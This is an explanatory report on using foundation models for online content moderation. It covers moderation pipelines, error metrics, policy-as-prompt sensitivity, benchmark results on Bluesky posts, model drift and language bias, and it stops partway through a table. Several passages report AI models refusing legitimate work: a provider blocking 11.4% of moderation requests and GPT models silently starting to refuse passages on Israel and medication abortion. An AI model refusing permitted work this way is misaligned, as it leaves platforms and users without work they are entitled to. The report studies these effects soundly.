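# Risks of using foundation models for content moderation

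## How content moderation works and where foundation models enter it

Content moderation means screening what people post on an online platform and acting on the posts and accounts that break the platform's rules or the law. The basic choice is to take a post down or leave it up, but platforms can also demote it so that fewer people see it (European Center for Not-for-Profit Law [ECNL], 2025). Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, this work counts as moderation whether a person or a machine does it.

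Platforms have automated part of content moderation for many years, first with spam filters and lists of banned words and then, from around 2016, with machine-learning classifiers (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). More recently, they have begun to use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. These include large language models (LLMs) and vision-language models, which also take images. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use LLMs for a "second opinion" on some content. By June 2026 the company said that AI did half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

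### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photo of blue pills with the caption "weekend sorted, message me" to a platform that bans drug sales. The post enters the moderation pipeline, the sequence of automated and human steps for detecting, judging and acting on content. Platforms arrange the steps differently, but the checks that take the least computation and human effort usually run first.

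The oldest of these is the keyword filter, which compares the caption with a list of banned terms. This caption names no drug, so it passes. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in spelling also get past such filters. If the list included the drug's name, the filter would block a recovery group's posts that mention the drug as well as a dealer's.

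The next step is hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of the photo and compares it with the fingerprints of known prohibited files. Platforms have long used this method against child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Meta's version relies on what the company calls Media Matching Service banks. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, mentions these banks in its paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The method's usual error is to miss new material, such as a photo that the dealer took this morning. A rarer but more far-reaching error occurs when someone adds a lawful image to the bank by mistake, because the system can then take down every copy that anyone uploads.

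The post then reaches a set of trained classifiers, each a narrower model that learned to detect one kind of violation from labelled examples. In a talk published as *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024), Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, explained that a classifier predicts what a human moderator would have decided. It therefore inherits the moderators' inconsistencies, and it gives a score without reasons that anyone could dispute. It also tends to rely on surface features. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026), a survey by Google staff, cites evidence that toxicity classifiers flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and miss implied hostility. The Muslim dating app Muzz had this problem with its earlier moderation tools, which often misclassified posts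 containing "Islam" or "Allah". A drug classifier might give the pill photo a score somewhere in the middle.

A model moderator is a foundation model that judges whether a post breaks a rule. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure they use at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. The input combines a task instruction, the policy text and the content, which can include the account's name, bio, country, follower count and recent posts. The model outputs a probability *p* that the content violates the policy, and the platform flags the post if *p* is at least a threshold τ. Engineers set τ on test data according to how they weigh false alarms against misses. Account information can affect the judgment. For example, a seller's caption about the weekend can look much more suspicious when the input includes the seller's bio and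 earlier posts.

Foundation models make distinctive errors. Work reviewed by Kath and colleagues shows that rewording the prompt can reverse a model's decision on an implicitly abusive sentence, and models tuned for caution flag benign material on historical violence or medicine. Their confidence scores can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability *p* clusters near 0 or 1 because the reasoning already contains the conclusion. A threshold is of little use when almost every score is extreme, so Liu and colleagues average the probability over several separately generated chains of reasoning.

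If the score exceeds the threshold, the platform removes the post, demotes it or suspends the account. Uncertain cases go to a human reviewer. The user can then appeal, and a person or another model reviews the decision.

### Counting the mistakes

Take 1,000 posts, of which 20 break a rule. The share of content that breaks the rules, here 2%, is the prevalence. A moderator flags 25 of the posts:

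| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 970 | 975 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The ten innocent posts in the first row become wrongful removals if the platform takes them down, and the five rule-breaking posts in the second row are missed violations.

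Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system can't get a good F1 score through high recall alone. A moderator that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall, 2% precision and an F1 of about 0.04. Plain accuracy can be high even for a moderator that never flags anything, which would classify 98% of posts correctly, compared with 98.5% for the moderator in the table.

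Precision depends heavily on the prevalence of violations. Suppose that only 2 posts in 1,000 break the rule, and the moderator still catches 75% of them and still wrongly flags about 1% of the rest. Its precision drops from 60% to about 13%. Precision on a test set full of violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where violations are rare.

Some platforms measure the prevalence of violating content by views instead of by number of posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), by Pinterest staff, defines prevalence as the fraction of views on a given day that went to violating content. Under this definition, a banned image that a million people saw counts far more than one that nobody saw.

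### The jobs that foundation models do now

York and McSherry (2026) trace the growth of automated moderation at Facebook in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. In 2017, Facebook called its use of AI against violent extremism "fairly recent". A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda material Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. The pandemic then reduced the human workforce, and platforms relied more on automation. LLMs changed how automated moderation works, since a platform can now give the model its written rules as instructions, an approach known as policy-as-prompt.

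Running a large model on every post is slow and expensive, so many platforms reserve it for cases that cheaper tools can't resolve. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at TikTok, which has two stages. First, a lightweight "router" compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and filters out the 97.5% of traffic that resembles none of them. A multimodal model then answers yes-or-no questions about the remaining videos, and the software converts the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system took 41% more automatic actions and precision improved by 19%. The system cost 1.5% as much as running the model on every video would have.

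The offline results from the same work suggest that a foundation model may not moderate well without fine-tuning. TikTok's older classifier reached an F1 of about 0.37. The foundation model, which was small by current standards, scored 0.31 without further training and 0.61 after fine-tuning on moderation data. The team drew its test videos from those the router had passed on to the model, so these scores leave out any violations among the other 97.5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router can miss violations. It seems most likely to miss a new kind of harmful video that resembles nothing in the bank.

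Kuaishou, another short-video platform, gives its model a broader role. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that a vision-language model there judges millions of videos a day from frames, titles, transcribed speech and user comments. They compare the design to common law because the model learns from a growing stock of decided cases. The team can retrain it daily as new violations appear. In live comparisons, the rate at which users reported videos fell by 20%. This is good evidence that viewers saw fewer videos they object to, but weaker evidence that fewer videos broke the rules, because users also report videos that are merely unpleasant and may never report a scam that fools them.

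Foundation models also help decide which cases people review. At Tencent, a model approves or blocks content without human review when its confidence is high. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) measures success by the share of cases handled this way, which a new training method raised by 15.3% on the company's video platform. Because this share depends on the model's confidence, the accuracy of its high-confidence decisions needs to be checked separately.

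Other uses are less visible to users. LLMs label the examples used to train smaller classifiers. Kath and colleagues cite a project on media bias in which three LLMs voted on 48,330 labels, and classifiers trained on those labels performed about as well as classifiers trained on human labels. Pinterest also uses an LLM for measurement, to label the daily samples behind its prevalence figures. Later in the pipeline, LLMs can summarise long threads for reviewers, draft the explanation that a user receives and collect the user's account for an appeal.

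### What Meta announced in March 2026

Meta announced the most prominent of these changes on March 19, 2026. Meta (2026) said it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement across its apps over "the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. The rules for users would stay the same. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools build on large language models and that the vendors include firms such as Accenture, whose staff reviewed posts by hand.

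Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased rollout. Meta promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" in an area only after the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all of its tests, and to compare the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Because this standard is relative, a system can meet it and still make many mistakes if the old one made more. Meta says each model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, but gives no values for them in that document.

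Meta said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a count of languages. Neither figure measures how well the systems process each language.

Meta says people still make some decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, and still write the policies and evaluate the models. Its examples do not include appeals over a single removed post. The same announcement introduced an AI support assistant meant to help users understand why Meta removed their content and what their appeal options are.

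It is disputed how closely practice has followed the plan. In July 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that wrongly banned users could often appeal only to more AI. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that staff called the changeover "a mess" in November and that Meta rejects this account.

### The case for adoption

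The most obvious reason to use foundation models for moderation is volume. Wang and colleagues describe hundreds of millions of new videos a day on high-traffic platforms, and no workforce can watch them all. Cost is another reason. People familiar with Meta's plans told the Financial Times that replacing human moderators with AI could save the company billions of dollars a year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

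Willner argues that LLMs can improve the quality of moderation. He said in his talk that moderators can work with perhaps five or six pages of rules, and that they eventually stop consulting them and rely on a rough version from memory. When Facebook first sent nudity moderation to India, reviewers told to remove anything sexually explicit took down photos of people kissing and holding hands. An LLM can take a much longer document and apply it afresh to each post. Willner has since co-founded a company that sells AI classification, which *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) discloses, but he was making the case before that article, and the weaknesses of human review that he lists are real.

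The strongest practical reason to use foundation models for moderation may be that they let platforms change rules quickly. Previously, a platform with a new rule had to retrain its moderators, wait for them to label thousands of examples, and then retrain its classifier. Liu and colleagues report that at Meta, training expert reviewers takes a couple of months, those reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, and a set of a few thousand good labels usually takes several months. With policy-as-prompt, a team edits the model's instructions instead. Where training still helps, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

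York and McSherry criticize automated moderation on free-expression grounds, but they say its main benefit is that it can spare people from viewing horrific material for little pay and with great harm to their mental health. They add that the people who train the models face much the same conditions, so some of the exposure shifts to them.

### Error, attack and the difficulty of seeing either

In the table of 1,000 posts, the ten wrongly flagged posts and the five missed ones are honest errors, meaning that nobody was trying to fool the system. Clearer rules, better training and a well-chosen threshold can reduce such errors, and a random sample of ordinary posts shows roughly how common they are.

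A model's 75% recall on last month's content predicts little about its recall on posts written to evade it. A dealer who discovers that the model overlooks a certain emoji will use that emoji in every post. Attackers can also try to get another person's lawful post removed.

Both kinds of error are hard to detect. The platform looks closely at the 25 posts it flagged, but the five violations it missed are among the 975 posts that no one opened. Finding them means paying people to read a sample in which about one post in 200 is a violation. A wrongful removal may come to light only if the user appeals. Even a careful review needs reference labels, the human judgments against which a platform scores its moderator, and these can be unreliable where one would least expect it. Willner recalled asking twelve Facebook employees, each with a year's experience of the task, to decide separately which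 images to report as child sexual abuse material. They agreed about 40% of the time.

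## How a written policy becomes a model's verdict, and the errors this causes

Under policy-as-prompt, a verdict can be wrong because the prompt states the rule badly or because the model misapplies a well-stated rule.

### From rule to verdict

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used to test models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The prompt starts with an instruction to act as an expert content moderator, followed by Bluesky's community guidelines, a list of labels with their codes and definitions, and the post's text and images. It ends with a request for one label code and a confidence score from 1 to 5, in a machine-readable format. Any code except the one for "no moderation" counts as a flag.

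Suppose the dealer's photo of blue pills goes through this prompt. The guidelines forbid the sale of controlled substances, but the labels cover things like nudity, threats and rudeness, not drug sales. The model would have to choose "other-unsafe", which the prompt reserves as a last resort. A shorter version of the prompt contains only the label definitions and leaves out the drug rule. The verdict on the photo may therefore depend on which parts of the policy an engineer pasted in. It also depends on what context the model receives, and in this test the model judged each post without the surrounding conversation or linked pages.

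In the older method, a classifier learns the policy from many human decisions. If tired moderators mislabel one drug post in ten at random, a classifier trained on thousands of their labels still learns the pattern in the other nine. Palla and colleagues call this "statistical smoothing". It reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but doesn't help when all the moderators misunderstand a rule in the same way. Prompting a model with the policy lacks this smoothing, so one ambiguous sentence in the prompt can affect every post to which it applies.

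On the other hand, a bad sentence in a policy is easier to find than a misunderstanding spread over ten thousand labels. Bernard reports a talk in which Willner said that policy writers working the older way cannot test a change quickly, which he compared to designing aircraft without a wind tunnel. He and Samidh Chakrabarti built a smaller model, COPE, for such tests. They trained it on several different policies and the verdicts each implies for a set of examples, so that it would follow whichever policy it was given. Willner, whose company sells this alternative to leading foundation models, says that those models are more swayed by their prior conceptions.

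### Five challenges and a test of wording

Palla and colleagues at Spotify describe five challenges for policy-as-prompt, the first of which is translating a policy into a prompt. Guidelines for human moderators leave a lot unsaid because their writers and readers share a background. A model may miss these unstated assumptions, and the only practical check is to compare its verdicts with human ones. Exceptions are a common difficulty. Many platforms ban certain statements but allow people to quote them to argue against them. Bernard describes work by Kristina Gligoric's team at Johns Hopkins University, in which LLMs failed to distinguish such counterspeech from the speech it quoted in at least 15–20% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced these errors substantially.

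The second challenge is that models react to the layout and phrasing of a prompt as well as to its meaning. The third is that a platform may come to prefer rules that a model can process easily and give up those that need judgment about context, which Palla and colleagues call technological determinism. The fourth is that engineers who edit prompts are now in effect making policy, often without training in it, and policy writers need to understand how models behave. The fifth is accountability, because it is hard to tell whether the wording, the model or the combination caused a bad verdict, and hard to decide which small edits to record formally.

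Palla and colleagues tested the second challenge on 2,115 short playlist requests that moderators at a large music platform had labelled. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sorted the requests into six categories, including hate, self-harm and "not violating". The team rewrote the policy several times while keeping its meaning nearly the same, and averaged five runs for each version. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. It scored 78.90% with a version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% with a concise one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.631), but its predictions for some texts differed between the two. Accuracy also changed when the policy was put into XML, YAML or JSON, which are formats for structured data.

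A further test added facts and examples to the policy in stages, much as real policies grow. Average accuracy rose, although accuracy in individual categories went up and down. The wordy version was longer but contained no new information, so length alone is probably not the problem.

Newer models still react to irrelevant wording, at least in some settings. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a single word to questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge. When the models had to answer with one token (roughly a word or part of a word), random words such as "banana" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59% to 46% and that of GPT-5-nano from 65% to 60%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The study did not test moderation, but a model that moderates by outputting only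 a label or a "yes" works under a similar constraint.

### When clear instructions meet the model's training

Training gives a model tendencies that may conflict with the platform's policy. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) measured how far a policy in the prompt overrides them. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first decided without a policy whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 posts from a hate-speech collection. The researchers then counted how many removals became approvals under a more permissive policy, and how many approvals became removals under a stricter one.

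Under the permissive policy, the models still removed between 20% and 49% of the posts they had first removed. Under the strict policy, they still allowed between 33% and 90% of the posts they had first allowed, with the highest figure for Llama on medical claims. These rates overstate the models' resistance to the new policies because they include posts on which the new policy agrees with the old verdict, such as harmless posts that should stay up even under a strict policy.

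When Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a strict hate-speech policy, it reversed only 21% of its earlier approvals, down from 48% with a prompt alone. They treat this as a deterioration, but the fine-tuned model removed 75% of the hateful posts and 79% of the offensive posts it had previously allowed, and only 5% of the posts that were neither. That is roughly what a strict policy requires. The experiment does show that a platform should first measure a model's verdicts without any policy, because otherwise it cannot tell which verdicts its policy has produced.

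Adding definitions doesn't always help. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found that explicit definitions of reclaimed slurs changed models' justifications more than their decisions.

### ModerationBench

The most direct comparison of prompted models with a working moderation system comes from Majumdar and colleagues. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 public Bluesky posts from 2025 in four equal subsets:

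| Subset | How the team chose the posts | Unsafe according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A uniform sample of all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced over nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts closest in meaning to the Moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities | 0% |

Two of the researchers independently labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions and a codebook they had developed on 100 pilot posts. A third settled the remaining disagreements. Overall agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than they finally judged unsafe. None of the annotators was a professional moderator.

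The team tested ten open-weight vision-language models and two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model received the policy in four versions. The shortest contained only the label definitions, in 242 words. The other three added guidelines explaining why Bluesky moderates, detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts, or both. The full text was about 3,000 words, which is short by industry standards. Meta's equivalent is more than 26,000 words.

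The detailed rules helped most, roughly halving the rate at which models flagged random posts and raising F1 by up to 25%. The guidelines alone helped some models, but less consistently. With bare definitions, the models flagged far more than the annotators did, presumably because a definition such as "rude or impolite content" has no stated limits. The detailed rules add limits, for example by exempting crude language that expresses exasperation at a situation without attacking anyone.

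On random posts, only 4–5% of the verdicts of two leading open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, changed across the four versions. Violations were rarer than these changes, so a prompt edit can change few verdicts and still have a large effect on F1.

Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators follow. The team used a Claude model to draft detailed rules based on Bluesky's transparency report and the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. The models therefore followed a reconstruction of the policy, and a platform using its own internal rules might get better results.

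### How far the models beat Bluesky's system

The results below are for random posts. The first five models received the full Bluesky policy. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral are specialised safety models, built to screen users' requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
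| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

The published figures behind these scores conflict. In one place, annotators judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe and Bluesky's system flagged 0.6%. Elsewhere the figures are 2.4% and 0.3%. Every flag by Bluesky's system was correct, so its recall should equal its flagging rate divided by the share of unsafe posts. The first pair gives 22% and the second gives 12%, which is the published recall. The recall figures in the table are also all multiples of 1/24, after rounding, so the scores appear to be plain yes-or-no counts over only 24 unsafe posts. Majumdar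 and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

On this reading, Gemini caught 16 of the 24 violations and wrongly flagged 13 posts, while Bluesky's system caught 3 violations. With so few violations, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at about 47% to 82% for Gemini and about 4% to 31% for Bluesky's system. They don't overlap, so Gemini's lead in recall is very unlikely to be luck, though its size is uncertain. The rankings among the models are less certain. Gemma also caught 16 violations, and it scored lower than Gemini only because it wrongly flagged nine more posts.

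The design of Bluesky's system helps explain its low recall. For six of the nine labels, software applies fixed thresholds to scores from Hive's image classifier, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Bluesky leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators, who cannot look at everything.

On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the leading models had F1 scores of about 0.92, and Bluesky's system scored about 0.91. The annotators judged roughly one in six of those labels to be wrong. On the Near-moderated posts, Gemini scored 0.83, while Bluesky's system was bound to score zero because the team had selected posts it hadn't labelled. More importantly, about a third of those posts broke the rules. None of the four leading models flagged any of the Safe posts.

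The specialised safety models did badly. Llama Guard 4 scored far below Llama 4 Scout, the general model the team compared it with, and under its own categories it flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. Giving it Bluesky's policy narrowed the gap but didn't close it, because its makers had trained it on one fixed list of harms and text in the prompt only partly overrode that training. Shieldstral's makers designed it to accept any policy, yet it flagged about a third of random posts. Good performance as a chatbot filter evidently doesn't guarantee good performance on social media posts.

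Another test replaced the detailed policy with past decisions, using ten example posts for each label. With typical examples, Gemini's F1 on random posts was 0.59, almost the same as with written rules, but the cost was 2.7 times as high for Gemini and 32 times as high for GPT-5.6. Choosing the examples most similar to the post under review raised the false-positive rate across ten models from 13.6% to 28.7%. Much of the increase came from harmless posts that models labelled rude. Gemini's provider also blocked 11.4% of requests about the Moderated posts in the example-based tests, apparently because the prompts contained so much explicit material. A platform that depends on a commercial model therefore needs a plan for posts that receive no verdict.

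### What these scores mean for a million posts

Take a million posts with a prevalence of 2.7%, and a moderator with Gemini's precision and recall:

- Violations: 1,000,000 × 0.027 = 27,000
- Caught: 27,000 × 0.67 ≈ 18,000
- Missed: 27,000 − 18,000 = 9,000
- Flagged in total: 18,000 / 0.55 ≈ 33,000
- Wrongly flagged: 33,000 − 18,000 = 15,000

The moderator clears about 98.5% of innocent posts, but nearly half of its flags are wrong because innocent posts outnumber violations by 36 to 1. If the true prevalence of violations is 2.4%, then out of a million posts it would catch about 16,000 violations, miss 8,000 and wrongly flag 13,000 innocent posts. At a prevalence of 2.7%, Bluesky's deployed system would catch about 3,000 violations and miss 24,000. It would flag no innocent posts if its perfect precision held up, but that precision was measured on only three flags.

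Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or around 3.7 million a day. At that volume, the model would wrongly flag about 55,000 posts daily. Some of these errors would do little harm on Bluesky, which allows labeled adult content, because they would only add an unnecessary label. A platform that deletes whatever the model flags would wrongly remove all of these posts.

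Speed need not be a major obstacle to using the full policy. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and an image per minute on a single high-end graphics processor when given the full policy, compared with 61 when given only the label definitions. At the slower rate, one processor would take two weeks to process a million such posts, so around fifty processors could keep up with Bluesky.

### Rules that no verdict mentions

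To find out which parts of the policy the models used, the team asked them to quote the passages behind each verdict on the Moderated posts. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma never cited 50.3%, Qwen never cited 47.5%, and neither cited 40.1%. The commercial models were similar.

This doesn't show that the models ignored half the policy, because the posts came from nine categories, such as nudity and threats, that rarely called for rules on copyright, spam or ban evasion. The rule a model quotes may also not be the one that determined its verdict. A platform can find out whether a model uses the uncited rules by writing test posts for each one and checking whether deleting the rule changes the verdict.

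The citations are more informative where two models disagreed. Gemma and Qwen usually chose the same label for a Moderated post, scoring 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement beyond chance, and they scored higher on the other subsets. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labelled it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen called it safe and cited the allowance for vigorous debate. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in each disagreement, and they barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.27).

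Legal theory distinguishes rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, because it settles most cases in advance. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because whoever enforces it has to weigh the circumstances. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) argues that Facebook moved from standards towards detailed rules in its hate-speech policy, while its AI enforcement works more like a standard. In this account, the model in effect applies "rules by the millions", a vast number of tiny context-dependent rules that nobody wrote down. The argument is legal and conceptual, but the Nazi-punching post illustrates it well, because both models had the same written rules and the outcome depended on how each weighed one rule against another.

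### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Two models, or two prompts for one model, can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual posts. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It arises because a test score records how many posts a system got wrong and says nothing about which ones. If two systems have error rates *e₁* and *e₂*, the share of posts *D* on which they disagree can lie anywhere in this range:

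|*e₁* − *e₂*| ≤ *D* ≤ *e₁* + *e₂*

The two prompts in the Spotify experiment each had an error rate of about 21%. Based on those rates alone, the prompts could have disagreed on almost no texts or on as many as 42%. The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, because at least one prompt must be wrong wherever they disagree.

A user's post can therefore be removed because the platform chose one wording over another without a reason to prefer it. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) demonstrated this effect experimentally in machine-learning moderation models and found that the inconsistency varied with a post's subject.

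Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, counted the verdicts that changed when a prompt was improved. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a policy on hateful and offensive speech and had it judge 500 posts from Twitter and Gab. It got 60.2% right. A stronger model then studied the errors on a separate set of 480 labelled posts and drafted ten additional rules, which raised accuracy on the 500 posts to 68.6%. The new rules corrected 79 wrong verdicts but made 37 right ones wrong, so the net gain of 42 posts involved at least 116 changed verdicts. In a second collection of posts, 49 verdicts went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong.

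Badhe and Tiwari explain that such damage is likely because someone who studies only the errors will write a rule that fits them, and the same rule often fits similar posts that the model already judged correctly. Their method therefore puts exceptions ahead of prohibitions and states when each rule does not apply. The model must also cite the rule behind each verdict. Software uses these citations to count how many verdicts each rule has corrected and how many it has made wrong. It keeps the reliable rules and sends the others back for rewriting or deletes them.

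Even without this machinery, a platform can use regression testing, a method from software engineering. It keeps a file of settled cases, reruns them after every edit to the prompt, and counts how many verdicts the edit corrected and how many it made wrong. A person then reviews the new errors before the prompt goes live. The test can only catch errors on the kinds of post in the file, so the file should include ordinary posts and lawful exceptions as well as past mistakes.

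An LLM may judge the same borderline post differently on a second run with the same prompt, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Case as Judge*. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness in its output, to zero reduces this variation. Their remedy, developed at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, takes the final decision away from the LLM. One model extracts the main claim and the suspicious passages from a post, and software then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 decided ones. Each case that is similar enough to the post counts as a vote for its own label. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

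When the policy changes, the staff relabel cases without changing the models. In a test on posts that set men and women against each other, a policy change had altered the correct label for 10,000 of 50,000 posts. The system reached precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% across the old and new policies. However, relabelling takes work, as did training the extraction model on 100,000 annotated posts. In effect, the method restores some of the smoothing that policy-as-prompt gives up.

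Letting several models vote is a simple way to reduce errors. If three models each judge 90% of posts correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Real models share many of their mistakes, so the gain is smaller, and the platform pays for three verdicts instead of one. Voting makes most sense for borderline posts, where a single model's verdict is least stable.

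### When the model changes and the rules do not

Replacing the model can change far more verdicts than adding a comma to its instructions. ModerationBench tested two generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models with the same label definitions and typical examples. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% of random posts and Gemma 4 flagged 7.1%, while the annotators flagged 2.4%. A platform that upgraded from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would cut its flags by three quarters without changing its policy. The change was an improvement here, but users would have seen enforcement loosen overnight with no announcement of new rules.

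A prompt that has passed its tests on one model needs testing again on the next, even if the two models have similar overall scores. Badhe and Tiwari gave three models the same hate-speech policy, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, had similar average F1 scores across the three categories (0.59 and 0.58). Yet Gemini wrongly labelled as hate speech 41% of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, and Gemma mislabelled 49%. The ten additional rules, which the team had tuned on Gemini, also raised Gemma's score by 6.6 points, but they made 31 of its correct verdicts wrong.

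Companies that offer models over the internet can also change them without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps asking several commercial models to repeat the same Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse many more passages about Israel. In early September GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Refusing to repeat a passage is different from judging a user's post, and an outsider cannot tell whether the model or a filter around it changed. But a platform that moderates with such a service is exposed to the same kind of shift, which it can detect by submitting a fixed set of posts at regular intervals and comparing the verdicts.

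Fixing the model version prevents most of these surprises. If a provider offers dated versions, a platform can stay on one until the next passes the platform's regression tests, though the provider may eventually withdraw the older version. A platform that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the same version indefinitely, and Gemma 4 performed close enough to Gemini 3.5 on Bluesky's posts to make that a realistic choice. But a fixed model's training data doesn't include slang, symbols or events that appeared later, and people trying to evade the model have as long as they need to learn what it misses.

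## Errors that fall on some groups more than others and repeat across platforms

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts in standard English and 10% of those in a dialect that accounts for one harmless post in nine. Its overall error rate on harmless posts is 2%, even though dialect speakers lose such posts at ten times the rate of everyone else. If several platforms use the same model, the same people may lose their posts on all of them.

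A foundation model can bring such differences to any platform that adopts it, because most of its training happens before the platform's rules are applied. The training text contains far more of some languages and dialects than of others, and safety training can make the model react strongly to certain words and topics.

### Languages

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on ordinary posts. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from eight languages and four countries, sampled from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time.

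The team then tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, open-source classifiers, and Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision. Overall, detection was worst for non-European languages. GPT-5.1's prompt contained only a short definition of hate speech. On Bluesky's posts, detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags, so a fuller policy might have improved GPT-5.1's precision here too.

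The clearest language-by-language figures are for Perspective API, which did best among the classifiers in all eight languages. These figures are average precision scores, which summarise precision across all possible thresholds. A perfect ranking of tweets scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence of the content being detected.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Average precision |
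|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 |

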